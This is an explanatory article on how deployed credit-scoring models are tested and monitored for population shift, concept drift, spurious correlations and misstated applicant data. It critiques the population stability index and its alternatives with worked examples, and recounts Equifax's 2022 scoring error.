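# Testing deployed credit models for data drift, spurious correlations and adversarial inputs

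## How credit models work and how they fail after deployment

A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit cards, car loans, mortgages and personal loans, and to set the price. Developers fit the model to records of past loans with known outcomes, and the lender then applies it to new applicants. This works as long as new borrowers behave like past borrowers with similar records. The model can fail after deployment because different people apply, the economy changes, a pattern in the old records had no lasting cause, or someone alters the data to get a better decision.

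### From application to price

Suppose a nurse asks a lender for $10,000 for one year. She states on the application her income, her employer and how long she has lived at her address. The lender also gets a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from many lenders. The three main bureaus in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The report lists her debts, past payments, account ages and recent credit applications.

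A scorecard is a credit model that turns these data into a score, and lenders usually group the scores into bands. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains that in a traditional scorecard each answer earns points, which add up to the score. (The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, is a US bank supervisor, and the text is a chapter of its examiners' manual that dates from 2007.) A machine-learning model combines the inputs in a way that is harder to interpret, but it also produces a number that the lender can convert into a probability of default (PD), the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period.

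A borrower's probability of default (PD) depends on the period it covers and on what counts as failing to repay. Equifax says the bureau score it sells indicates how likely a consumer is to fall more than 90 days behind in the next 24 months. A lender that used the same definition over 12 months would get a lower PD for the same person.

Say the nurse's PD is 4%. The lender has a cut-off: it refuses anyone whose PD is above 10%, so she passes. Next comes the price. If the lender expects to lose 60% of the balance when a loan defaults, its expected loss on her loan is

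PD × share lost × amount = 0.04 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $240,

or 2.4% of the loan. The lender adds 5% for the cost of its own borrowing, 3% for running costs and 2% for profit, and offers her 12.4%. Now suppose that her true chance of default was 8%. The expected loss is $480, and the planned profit of $200 has become a loss of $40 (leaving aside the interest that a defaulter also fails to pay). She would still have passed the cut-off. The error did not change the decision to lend at all, only the price, which makes it easy to overlook.

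### Ranking borrowers and predicting how many will default

A lender wants a model with good rank-ordering, meaning that it places riskier borrowers below safer ones, and good calibration, meaning that its predicted default rates closely match observed ones. A model can be good at one and bad at the other.

In an example from the FDIC manual, a bureau's chart indicates that 1 in 20 consumers with a certain score will turn into a bad account, but a bank that lends to people with that score finds that 5 in 20 do. The score may still rank the bank's customers correctly, with higher-scoring customers defaulting less often, but the bank's estimate of defaults at that score is too low by a factor of five. The OCC (2006), which supervises US national banks, also warned in workshop slides that a model chosen for its ability to separate high from low risk may predict the likelihood of default poorly.

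The usual measure of rank-ordering is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the number has a simple meaning. Take five borrowers with PDs of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%. The borrowers at 6% and 20% default and the other three repay. Pair every defaulter with every repayer, which gives six pairs. In five of them the defaulter had the higher PD; the exception pairs the defaulter at 6% with the repayer at 10%. The AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half, so here it is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient instead, which stretches the same measure so that random ranking scores 0:

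Gini = 2 × AUC − 1 = 0.67.

Halving all five PDs, to 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, doesn't change the order of any pair, so the AUC and the Gini stay the same, but the lender now charges half as much for expected losses. Conversely, a model that gives every applicant the portfolio's average default rate predicts the total number of defaults correctly but has an AUC of 0.5, which makes it useless for choosing among applicants.

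### Population shift and concept drift

Write X for the data that a lender records about an applicant and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default. The pattern of records and outcomes together then splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

P(X) describes who applies and what their records look like. P(Y|X), which a credit model tries to approximate, describes how often people with a given record default. A population shift, also called covariate shift in the statistical literature, is a change in P(X). Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that people with the same recorded data have become more or less likely to default. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey of the field, uses "concept drift" more broadly for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changed. The narrower sense is more useful to a lender because the two changes appear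 in different places and at different times.

A portfolio of 1,000 loans illustrates the difference. When the developers built the model, 800 borrowers were salaried and 200 were self-employed, with default rates of 3% and 8% respectively. The model's only input is employment type, and it predicts those two rates. Two things could then happen to the lender.

| | Salaried (loans / defaults) | Self-employed (loans / defaults) | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed | AUC |
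|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development sample | 800 / 24 | 200 / 16 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Population shift | 500 / 15 | 500 / 40 | 55 | 55 | 0.62 |
| Concept drift | 800 / 24 | 200 / 31 | 40 | 55 | 0.69 |

Defaults rise from 40 to 55 in both cases. Under the population shift, more self-employed people borrow but each group defaults at the same rate as before, so the model predicts the increase correctly. The lender earns the interest it planned on each loan. Under the concept drift, the mix of borrowers stays the same and the model still predicts 40 defaults, but the self-employed now default at 15.5%, nearly twice the rate the lender priced into their loans.

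In the concept-drift row, the AUC in the last column rises from 0.60 to 0.69 because the group that the model already ranked as riskier has become riskier still. A lender that tracked only AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though it began losing the lender money that year.

The population-shift row assumes that the 8% was exactly right, but a real model is an approximation, and it is most accurate for the kinds of borrower who were common in its training data. If that data included only a handful of self-employed people, the 8% may have been little better than a guess, and any error will matter more when many self-employed people apply. This is why the FDIC manual tells banks not to rely on models developed solely on prime borrowers (those with good credit records) when they lend to subprime ones. It is also why lenders monitor P(X), most often with the population stability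 index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores or of an input has moved from the development sample.

Concept drift can affect good models too. FICO, which produces the best-known US credit score, writes that its score is meant to rank borrowers, not to give a fixed estimate of risk. In its tracking of credit-card accounts, the odds of repayment at a given score peaked in the first years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government stimulus and payment relief kept defaults low, and fell back as that help ended. FICO attributes such changes to factors outside the traditional credit file, such as the economy or lenders' own standards. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on what the lender records. If many borrowers lose their jobs and the model has no input for employment, people with identical records start defaulting more often,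 which is a change in P(Y|X). If employment were an input, much of the same event would appear as a change in P(X).

### Late outcomes and missing outcomes

Both kinds of change are hard to manage because lenders learn slowly how each loan turned out. With a 24-month definition of default, a lender must wait two years after making a loan to know for certain that it is good. If a model is released in January 2026, the newest loans in its training data date from January 2024, even if development took no time. The first month of loans it approves will have complete outcomes in January 2028, so the lender can first fully check the model's decisions four years after the newest training loans were made. With a 12-month definition, the gap is two years.

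Some evidence arrives sooner, because a loan that defaults in its sixth month can be counted as a default right away. A sudden, large rise in defaults therefore shows up early, while a modest rise takes longer to distinguish from chance.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for outcomes the blind period and describes what a lender can detect during it. The lender can detect a change in P(X) at once, because it has every application on file. No method that uses only inputs can detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. In the table above, the concept-drift row has the same 800 salaried and 200 self-employed borrowers as the development sample, so no comparison of application data could tell the two apart.

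The other gap in the evidence is permanent, because a lender observes repayment only for the people it approved. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that LendingClub, a US online lender, issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications in 2012. Of all the applications, 46% had a credit score below 660, and LendingClub issued no loans to that group. Its data for that year therefore contain no evidence of how those applicants would have repaid. If such a lender later lowers its cut-off, its model will be making predictions about applicants unlike any in its repayment data.

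Missing outcomes distort tests as well as training. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a test set drawn from approved loans contains the applicants the lender judged least risky, so a model performs better on it than on everyone who applies. Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, assigning assumed outcomes to rejected applicants, for instance by extending the pattern found among approved ones. The results are only as reliable as the assumption. If a manager turned some people down for reasons missing from the data, rejected applicants will differ from approved ones with the same record. Lenders could observe outcomes instead of assuming them by approving a random sample of applicants regardless of score and tracking whether they repay. Few lenders do this because it means making loans they expect to lose money on.

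### Spurious correlations and adversarial inputs

A spurious correlation is a link between an input and default that held in the training data for a reason that won't last. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes links that exist in the world but are irrelevant to the task from links created by how the data were collected, which it attributes to selection. Selection is common in credit data. Suppose a cautious loan officer at one branch talked to every applicant and turned away those with good records but poor plans. The loans she approved rarely defaulted, so a model fitted to them gives applicants at that branch a low PD. If the lender then automates its approvals, the conversations stop and the branch's borrowers start defaulting as often as everyone else's, but the model still gives them a low PD.

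The economy has not changed, but this looks like concept drift in the lender's figures because borrowers with the same recorded data default more often than before. The branch never made anyone a safer borrower. Asking why the link existed could have revealed the problem before release, though it could not have revealed a future recession. A related concern is the proxy, an input that stands in for another trait, such as race or wealth. A proxy may predict default quite reliably and still be an input that a lender should not use or is not allowed to use.

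An adversarial input is data that someone has altered on purpose to change the model's decision. Suppose an applicant who earns $45,000 writes $60,000 on the form, and the model's estimate of her probability of default (PD) falls from 12% to 9%, below the 10% cut-off. Her actual chance of default has not changed. Income on a form is a mutable feature, which means an input that an applicant can change or misstate. A date of birth confirmed by the bureau is much harder to change or misstate. Paying off a credit card before applying also changes an input, but it is not an attack, because the applicant really does owe less.

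If many applicants overstate their income, recorded incomes drift upwards, and a check on P(X) may detect the change. People recorded at $60,000 also begin to default more often. This is a change in P(Y|X), which the lender will discover a year or two later. A small number of careful attackers would barely change the overall distribution. Solozobov makes this point about payment fraud, where attackers match the statistical profile of legitimate customers while changing what they do.

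### What lenders test, and when

Developers test a model first, and in an out-of-time test they compare its predictions with outcomes on loans made after the period covered by the training data. For example, they might fit a model to loans from 2020 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. This shows how the model performs after one year of real change, but if 2023 was an ordinary year, it gives little idea of how the model would perform in a bad one.

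Next, people independent of those who built the model validate it by reviewing the data, the assumptions, the choice of inputs and the test results. This review is the natural time to ask why one branch looks so safe. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank supervisors issued jointly, validation generally takes place before a model's first use. Validators usually review the model again when it changes or its results get worse.

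A model stress test is a planned test of a model under altered data or economic conditions. Testers might cut every applicant's recorded income by a fifth and count how many decisions change, or set the default rate of the self-employed to 15.5% and calculate what the lender would lose at its current prices. Lenders should run stress tests before releasing a model, and again whenever they change it or enter a new market. The tests can cover conditions that have not occurred in any past year, but only if someone thinks to include them.

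Bank supervisors use "stress test" to mean a capital stress test, in which a supervisor sets out a severe recession and checks whether a bank would have enough capital left after its losses. Take a bank with $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital. If 12% of the loans default and the bank loses 60% of each, it loses $7.2 million and has $0.8 million left. The capital test checks whether $0.8 million is enough. A model stress test of the same bank would check whether its credit model, given the applications and accounts of a recession, would produce PDs anywhere near 12%. Banks use models to project their losses in the supervisor's scenario, so a model that underestimates defaults in a recession makes the bank's capital look safer than it is.

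Red-teaming is an organised attempt by people acting as adversaries to make a system fail, so that its owner can fix it. A stress tester chooses the altered conditions in advance, whereas a red team adjusts each attempt according to how the model responded to the last one. A dishonest applicant or broker would do much the same, so red-teaming is the more suitable test for adversarial inputs. Lenders can do it before release, when a fix is cheapest, and repeat it once the model is in use and outsiders have had time to study its decisions. If a red team finds no failures, it may not have tried the right attack.

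Monitoring begins on the day of release and lasts as long as the model is in use. In the first months, the lender has only inputs, scores and approval rates to compare with the development sample. It can also compare the model's scores with those of another model. The FDIC manual recommends this as a check that lenders can make before outcomes are known, though a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. As loans mature, the lender compares predicted with observed defaults, which the Federal Reserve guidance calls outcomes analysis. If the model still ranks borrowers correctly by risk but predicts too many or too few defaults, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking no longer holds, the lender probably needs a new model, which it must build from loans that are already a year or two old.

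## The population stability index

A lender that is waiting for outcomes can still check whether its applicants resemble the people in the development sample, the records from which it built the model. The most widely used measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts both groups into the same score bands and compares the shares. If p_i is band i's share of the development sample and q_i is its share of current applicants, then

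PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all bands. A band whose share has not changed adds nothing. Any other band adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. Lenders also calculate a PSI for single inputs, such as income, by dividing them into bands in the same way.

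| Score band | Development share (p) | Current share (q) | q − p | ln(q/p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | −0.03 | −0.163 | 0.005 |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.004 |

The total is 0.047. Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 (0.2 at some lenders) warrants investigation, and anything higher indicates a serious change. This population counts as stable, although the riskiest band's share of applicants has risen by half.

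The formula comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i), measures how poorly the shares p fit data that follow the shares q, and its value changes if p and q are swapped. PSI adds the two versions, which are 0.024 and 0.023 in the example, so it doesn't matter which sample comes first. An empty band makes the logarithm infinite, so the lender has to merge bands or leave that one out.

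### Where the thresholds came from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the name and the thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis used 0.10 and 0.25 in an example, without tying either number to a particular size of population change or to the amount of chance variation in a sample. Solozobov classes the alternative threshold of 0.2 as a heuristic without theoretical grounding. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that lenders apply the thresholds without knowing how often they produce a false alarm or miss a real change.

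Statisticians can work out the false alarms. When the changes are small, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, so PSI is close to Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i. That is Pearson's chi-square statistic, the standard measure of whether counts differ from expected counts by more than chance, divided by the sample size. If the development sample has n people, the current sample has m, there are B bands, and nothing has really changed, then

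PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

A chi-square variable's average equals its degrees of freedom, so the average PSI when the distribution has not changed is about (1/n + 1/m)(B − 1).

If each sample in the earlier example has 1,000 people, dividing the PSI of 0.047 by 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 gives 23.7. The "stable" population has clearly changed, because with five bands, and so four degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a figure that high about once in 11,000 tries. With 100 people in each sample, the same PSI gives only 2.4, which two random samples from an unchanged population would exceed about two times in three.

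Small samples can also produce the opposite error, a high PSI when the population hasn't changed. With 100 people in each sample and ten bands, an unchanged population has an average PSI of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. By the same approximation, PSI would exceed 0.1 in 83% of comparisons and 0.25 in 19%. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a case with the same amount of sampling noise, using 50 borrowers, ten bands and fixed development shares. PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of a million simulated samples, so the approximation, if anything, understates how often PSI gets that high by chance.

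In large samples, false alarms from PSI are very rare. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) reports a million simulations of an unchanged population at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million people, and PSI never reached 0.1. With 10,000 people and ten bands, chance raises PSI above 0.0017 only one time in twenty, so the lower threshold of 0.1 is roughly sixty times higher than a test for any change would need.

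A large lender does not want an alarm about every detectable change. In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lender whose customers shift from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, yet hardly anyone would rebuild a scorecard over such a small shift. One advantage of using a fixed threshold is that it judges a change by its size, regardless of the number of customers sampled.

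PSI is also a poor measure of size, because it depends on how the lender draws the bands. Suppose each of ten bands held 10% of the development sample, and the shares now alternate between 5% and 15%. PSI is 0.275, which counts as a serious change. If the lender merges adjacent bands in pairs, as du Pisanie and Visagie did, each of the five new bands holds the expected 20%, so PSI is zero.

### Proposed replacements

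The Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is the chi-square form, Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i, but Potgieter and colleagues set its thresholds in a new way. A lender picks a tolerance δ, the largest change in any band's share that it will ignore, and a larger tolerance, say 2δ, that it considers serious. The red line is the PRS that a sample would exceed only 5% of the time if the population had moved by the worst pattern of changes within δ. The amber line is the PRS that a sample would fall below only 10% of the time if the population had moved by the worst pattern within 2δ. Both lines depend on the sample size and the number of bands.

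The team compared the two methods on anonymised portfolios from a large South African financial company, each with equal expected numbers in every band.

| Borrowers and bands | Borrowers per band (expected) | PSI | Lewis's rule | PRS status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 5 bands | 2 to 14 (10) | 0.310 | Red | Amber |
| 500 in 10 bands | 35 to 75 (50) | 0.060 | Green | Red |
| 2,000 in 10 bands | 160 to 250 (200) | 0.020 | Green | Red |
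| 10,000 in 20 bands | 150 to 650 (500) | 0.106 | Amber | Red |
| 10,000 in 20 bands | 440 to 572 (500) | 0.0045 | Green | Red |

The fourth row is the best argument against the old thresholds, because PSI barely reached amber even though two of the bands had lost about two-thirds of their expected borrowers. The last row is harder to defend, because the recommended formula sets δ as a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, δ is 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 people per band. If the bands' PDs average 5%, a shift of that size changes the portfolio's average PD by at most 0.15 percentage points. With a million borrowers in ten equal bands, δ would be 0.02 points. The formula therefore brings back the oversensitivity that a tolerance was supposed to prevent. A lender can choose a fixed δ instead, within limits, but it has to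 decide how much change matters to its business. The comparison also includes no data on defaults, so it cannot show whether any of the red portfolios needed a new model.

Other proposals drop the link to sample size altogether. du Pisanie and Visagie take the largest relative change in any band and compare it with a limit chosen by the lender, which can leave out bands where it refuses everyone anyway. du Pisanie and colleagues add an effect size, which divides each band's change by its natural spread and averages the results, and an overlap statistic, the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. The five-band example gives a different impression under each:

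| Measure | Value in the example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.047 | Stable (below 0.1) |
| PRS, 1,000 current applicants | 0.052 | Red (line at about 0.012) |
| Largest relative change | 50% | Depends on the lender's limit |
| Weighted effect size | 0.104 | Just large enough to matter (above 0.1) |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 90% of the two distributions coincide |

The overlap is the easiest to explain to a manager. The rule of thumb for the effect size comes from simulated examples in the review, so it's not obviously better founded than Lewis's.

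Another candidate, the prediction accuracy index of Ross Taplin and Clive Hunt, compares the average variance of the model's predictions at review with that at development. Du Pisanie and colleagues object that it can miss a complete change of population. In their toy example, the development values are −2, 1 and 1 and the new values are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. No value recurs, yet the index is 0.86, well inside the "no substantial change" range. But the new values lie close to the old ones, so a model fitted to the old data may predict quite well for them. The index assesses whether the model still has enough data behind its predictions, which is arguably more useful than detecting any change in the population.

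### Daily monitoring and false alarms

All these calculations concern a single comparison. A lender that checks many inputs every day is more likely to get a false alarm by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the underlying data did not change. Each day's batch was a random draw from the Adult Income data, a standard set of about 30,000 records with 14 inputs, unrelated to loans. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 records, repeated each run with five random seeds, and used ten bands and a PSI cut-off of 0.2.

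| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The counts are higher than the chi-square formula predicts. For 14 independent inputs and 100 records a day, the formula predicts about 7 days with an alarm on at least one input, but Singh found 29. The formula is inaccurate for inputs with nearly empty bands, which may explain the gap. A small lender should therefore simulate its false-alarm rate with its own data and batch sizes before trusting any published threshold. It could also pool a month of applications before calculating PSI, but it would then learn about changes later.

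Singh tested four other detectors. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Two kernel methods compare all inputs at once, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to separate new records from old ones. The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. It detected an artificial 20-year change in people's ages on up to 90% of days, whereas one kernel method detected almost nothing.

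These comparisons deserve some caution. One test a day at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but KS averaged at most 0.4. The paper also says that a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to account for the number of inputs, greatly reduced false alarms, but its tables show identical counts with and without the correction. It gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The result for PSI in small batches is more believable because theory and other simulations support it.

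### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

Even a real, large shift may do no harm. In the conference slides *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, Forrest and Djurovic (2025) built a small scorecard with two inputs on invented data and then changed the data in two ways. First they increased the number of borrowers in one very safe group from 1,000 to 6,010 and left its default rate at 0.2%. PSI came to 0.75, three times the "serious" threshold, but a scorecard refitted to the new data was almost the same as the old one. Then they kept the overall mix of borrowers almost the same but altered the default rates. One small group grew from 100 to 142 borrowers, and its default rate rose from 5% to 33%. PSI was only 0.005, but one category of the first input, which had multiplied the odds of default by about 9.5 in the original scorecard, multiplied them by 1.3 in the refitted one.

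The second change is mostly concept drift, which PSI cannot detect. The same can happen in an ordinary portfolio. Suppose 1,000 loans fall into the five bands exactly as in the development sample, with 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 loans, and the lender expects 12, 12, 12, 3 and 1 of them to default. If a recession doubles the default rate in every band, 80 loans default instead of 40, but PSI is still zero.

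Population shifts can still give some warning, and Forrest and Djurovic propose a way to identify the harmful ones. If a scorecard described every group's risk correctly, a change in who applies would not change its fitted weights. The scorecard in their example ignores a strong interaction between its two inputs, so its best-fitting weights depend on how many borrowers fall into each group. Before release, the developers calculate which population changes would alter the fitted weights most and give each group a risk weight accordingly. After release, the lender multiplies each group's change in numbers by its risk weight and adds up the results to get a warning score. In the example, 21 extra borrowers in one group contributed far more to the score than all the other changes combined.

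The same calculation shows when ordinary PSI is good enough. On a second invented data set, which was more evenly balanced, a suitably adjusted PSI of the data stayed within about 4% of the PSI between the old and refitted models, while on the imbalanced set the two could differ by up to half. The method relies on a first-order approximation, which works best for small shifts, and the slides include no test on a lender's real loans. Still, it estimates the right thing, which is how much a shift would change the model.

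### Watching a model while outcomes are pending

Despite its many faults, PSI is worth calculating because it takes almost no effort, doesn't require loan outcomes and can help a lender catch broken data. Suppose an income feed switches from annual to monthly figures, so that $48,000 becomes $4,000. If each of five income bands held 20% of applicants before, and 96% now land in the lowest band with 1% in each of the others, PSI is about 3.5. That is high enough that disagreements about thresholds don't matter, and the lender can stop the model the same day instead of discovering the error through defaults a year later. An error that alters only some records, as a coding error at Equifax did in 2022, would raise PSI much less.

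A high PSI does not show why the distribution shifted, so someone has to investigate before deciding whether to fix the data, adjust the model or do nothing. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. When a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing purposes, everybody gains an enquiry and many applicants look riskier, though nobody's chance of default has changed. The same review warns that two inputs may shift in opposite directions and leave the average PD unchanged, which is a reason to check inputs as well as scores.

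Solozobov sets out seven kinds of evidence that are available before loan outcomes are known. Two are the familiar checks for changes in scores and in inputs. A third is the model's own uncertainty. A lender can use the model's PDs to estimate how accurate its decisions will be, provided the PDs are right. If they have become too low, the estimate will be too optimistic, so this check fails when the lender needs it most.

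The other four can detect some changes in the link between records and defaults. A lender can compare the model with a second one, though both may be wrong in the same way. It can count manual overrides, complaints and escalated cases, though these also depend on staffing and policy. It can use substitute outcomes from other data, such as a missed first payment or a default on another lender's loan. It can also extrapolate from early defaults. If 0.5% of past loans had defaulted after six months and 2% after twelve, a new group with 1% after six months would be projected to reach about 4% after twelve. That would reveal the doubled defaults that PSI missed, six months before the full outcomes are known. The projection assumes that the timing of defaults has not changed, so it will be too high if borrowers are only defaulting sooner.

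Solozobov tested only the first three kinds, using 590,540 online transactions with fraud labels rather than loans. He trained a simple model on the first month and monitored the next five. When he added growing amounts of noise to three of the 52 inputs, the combined indicator fell in all five months. When he changed only the labels, so that the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, the indicator did not change in any month. That was certain in advance, because none of the three checks uses labels. The 100% detection rate for added noise is less impressive than it sounds, because a detection meant that the indicator was at least 0.05 lower than in the same month without the noise, and a working lender has no such unaltered copy of the month for comparison.

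### Explaining a fall in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

Once lenders know which borrowers defaulted, many use the KS statistic to measure how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. As in the drift test above, KS is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but here it compares the scores of borrowers who defaulted with those of borrowers who repaid. If 60% of defaulters and 29% of repayers are at or below a given score, the gap at that score is 31 percentage points. A fall in KS may mean that the model has decayed, but it may equally mean that the lender started a new product, or raised its cut-off and so removed the applicants who were easiest to identify as risky.

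In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026), a model validator at Citigroup writing in a personal capacity, proposes checking the possible causes of a fall in KS in a fixed order. The first step is to test whether chance could explain the fall. The lender's validator redraws both samples many times with replacement, recalculates the fall each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The search for causes continues only if the whole range lies beyond the lender's limit, which Wang set at a 20% relative fall. In one simulated case KS fell by 20.5%, but the range included falls smaller than 20%, so the lender would only monitor the model more often.

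In the second step, the validator sets aside products that exist in only one of the two periods and reweights the older loans to match the current mix of business. In one simulation, the model separated good from bad borrowers well in segment A and poorly in segment B. Segment A shrank from 70% to 30% of loans, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, even though the model's performance within each segment did not change. Weighting each old loan in A by 30/70 and each in B by 70/30 shows what KS would have been under the new mix. The current KS was only 1.5% lower than that figure, so the diagnosis stopped there.

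The third step applies the same idea to all the inputs to explain any remaining fall. A classifier is trained to distinguish old loans from current ones, and old loans that resemble current ones receive more weight. In Wang's first example, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old loans had a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained practically the whole fall. In a second example, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted old loans had a KS of 75.4%, so the change in borrowers did not explain the fall. The fourth step attributes any fall left unexplained to the model, which is then recalibrated, given new inputs or rebuilt.

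The order is sensible because the explanations that are easiest to check come first, but "the model" in step four includes everything that the earlier steps failed to capture. A recession that acts through inputs the lender doesn't record would therefore be attributed to the model. Reweighting also can't help with current borrowers who have no counterparts among the old loans. In one of Wang's simulations, the classifier had an AUC of 0.644 even though the inputs had the same distribution in both periods and a perfect check would have given 0.5, so validators should not treat the classifier's AUC as proof of a shift. Wang reports no results on real loans.

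The procedure also starts only when KS falls. In the recession example, KS rises from 31% to 33%, much as AUC did in the earlier case of concept drift. The lender would therefore have to find its losses by comparing predicted with observed defaults.

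## Credit files changed by error and by policy

A credit file can change even when the borrower has not. In spring 2022, a software error caused Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. Policy can also change files. From 2020, US student loans in a payment pause appeared as current, and missed payments did not return to the files until 2025.

### Equifax's fixed date

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code of its Online Model Server, an older system that calculated scores and sent them to lenders. A scoring model works from attributes, which are summary figures calculated from the credit file, and many of these depend on today's date. A Federal Reserve list of attributes includes the number of months since the oldest account was opened and the number of accounts opened in the past 24 months. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some models began to measure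 such attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. (The CFPB, or Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, is the US regulator of consumer finance.)

The CFPB gives one example of an affected attribute, whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives two more examples from an anonymous source in the credit resale industry: the number of inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account.

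Suppose the fixed date was 1 March and someone applied for a loan on 1 April. Her oldest account would look a month younger than it was, which tends to lower a score. A credit card application she made on 20 March would not be counted, which tends to raise it. So the error could move scores in either direction.

Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice to lenders from one of the two big buyers of US mortgages, put the share of scores affected at about 12%. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB counted only scores that were too low, and found that more than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost at least 25. If the two counts cover the same people, up to about 160,000 others may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Those errors would have cost lenders money by making borrowers look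 safer than they were.

Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change, because the server was returning "unexpected score values", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The settlement doesn't specify who noticed the values. Equifax fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, so it kept sending wrong scores for more than two weeks after it began to investigate. National Mortgage Professional reported on 27 May that Equifax had first notified lenders about a week earlier, roughly six weeks after the fix.

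The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, but this also covered how Equifax handled consumers' disputes, so it is unclear how much was for the scoring error. Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000. It paid New York $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, and reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers that had corrected their customers' prices. The largest sum is a $100 million class settlement, which a federal court preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Kiplinger says the settlement could cover roughly 4 million people, or about $25 each before any costs. A final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Equifax admitted no wrongdoing in any of these cases.

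The number of people who got a worse decision is harder to establish. Equifax said its initial analysis suggested the number was small. Fannie Mae decided that the errors were not "material" under its rules for lenders, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). But a change of a few points can decide the outcome for someone just below a cut-off, and the public figures don't show how many people were in that position.

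### What lenders could have noticed

A lender watching the PSI of its scores would almost certainly have noticed nothing. The source quoted by National Mortgage Professional gave Equifax's own breakdown for mortgage scores: about 88% did not change, under 9% moved by up to 10 points, under 3% by 11 to 20, and under 1% by more than 20. Take 8.5%, 2.6% and 0.9% for the last three groups, and make the damage as visible as possible by assuming that they all fell, by 10, 20 and 40 points respectively. If the lender's score bands are 50 points wide and applicants are spread evenly within them, the share of each band that drops into the one below is

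0.085 × 10/50 + 0.026 × 20/50 + 0.009 × 40/50 = 0.035.

If the bands normally hold 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of applicants, the riskiest band grows to 10.7% and the safest shrinks to 9.7%. The PSI is 0.001, a hundredth of the lowest usual threshold. Comparing two samples of 10,000 people from an unchanged population would give a PSI of 0.0008 on average.

PSI is so insensitive because it squares small changes, and each change is proportional to the share of applicants affected. An error that hits 12% of applicants therefore adds only about 0.12² = 1.4% of what it would add if it hit everyone. Even if it hit everyone, PSI in this example would be about 0.06, which still counts as stable.

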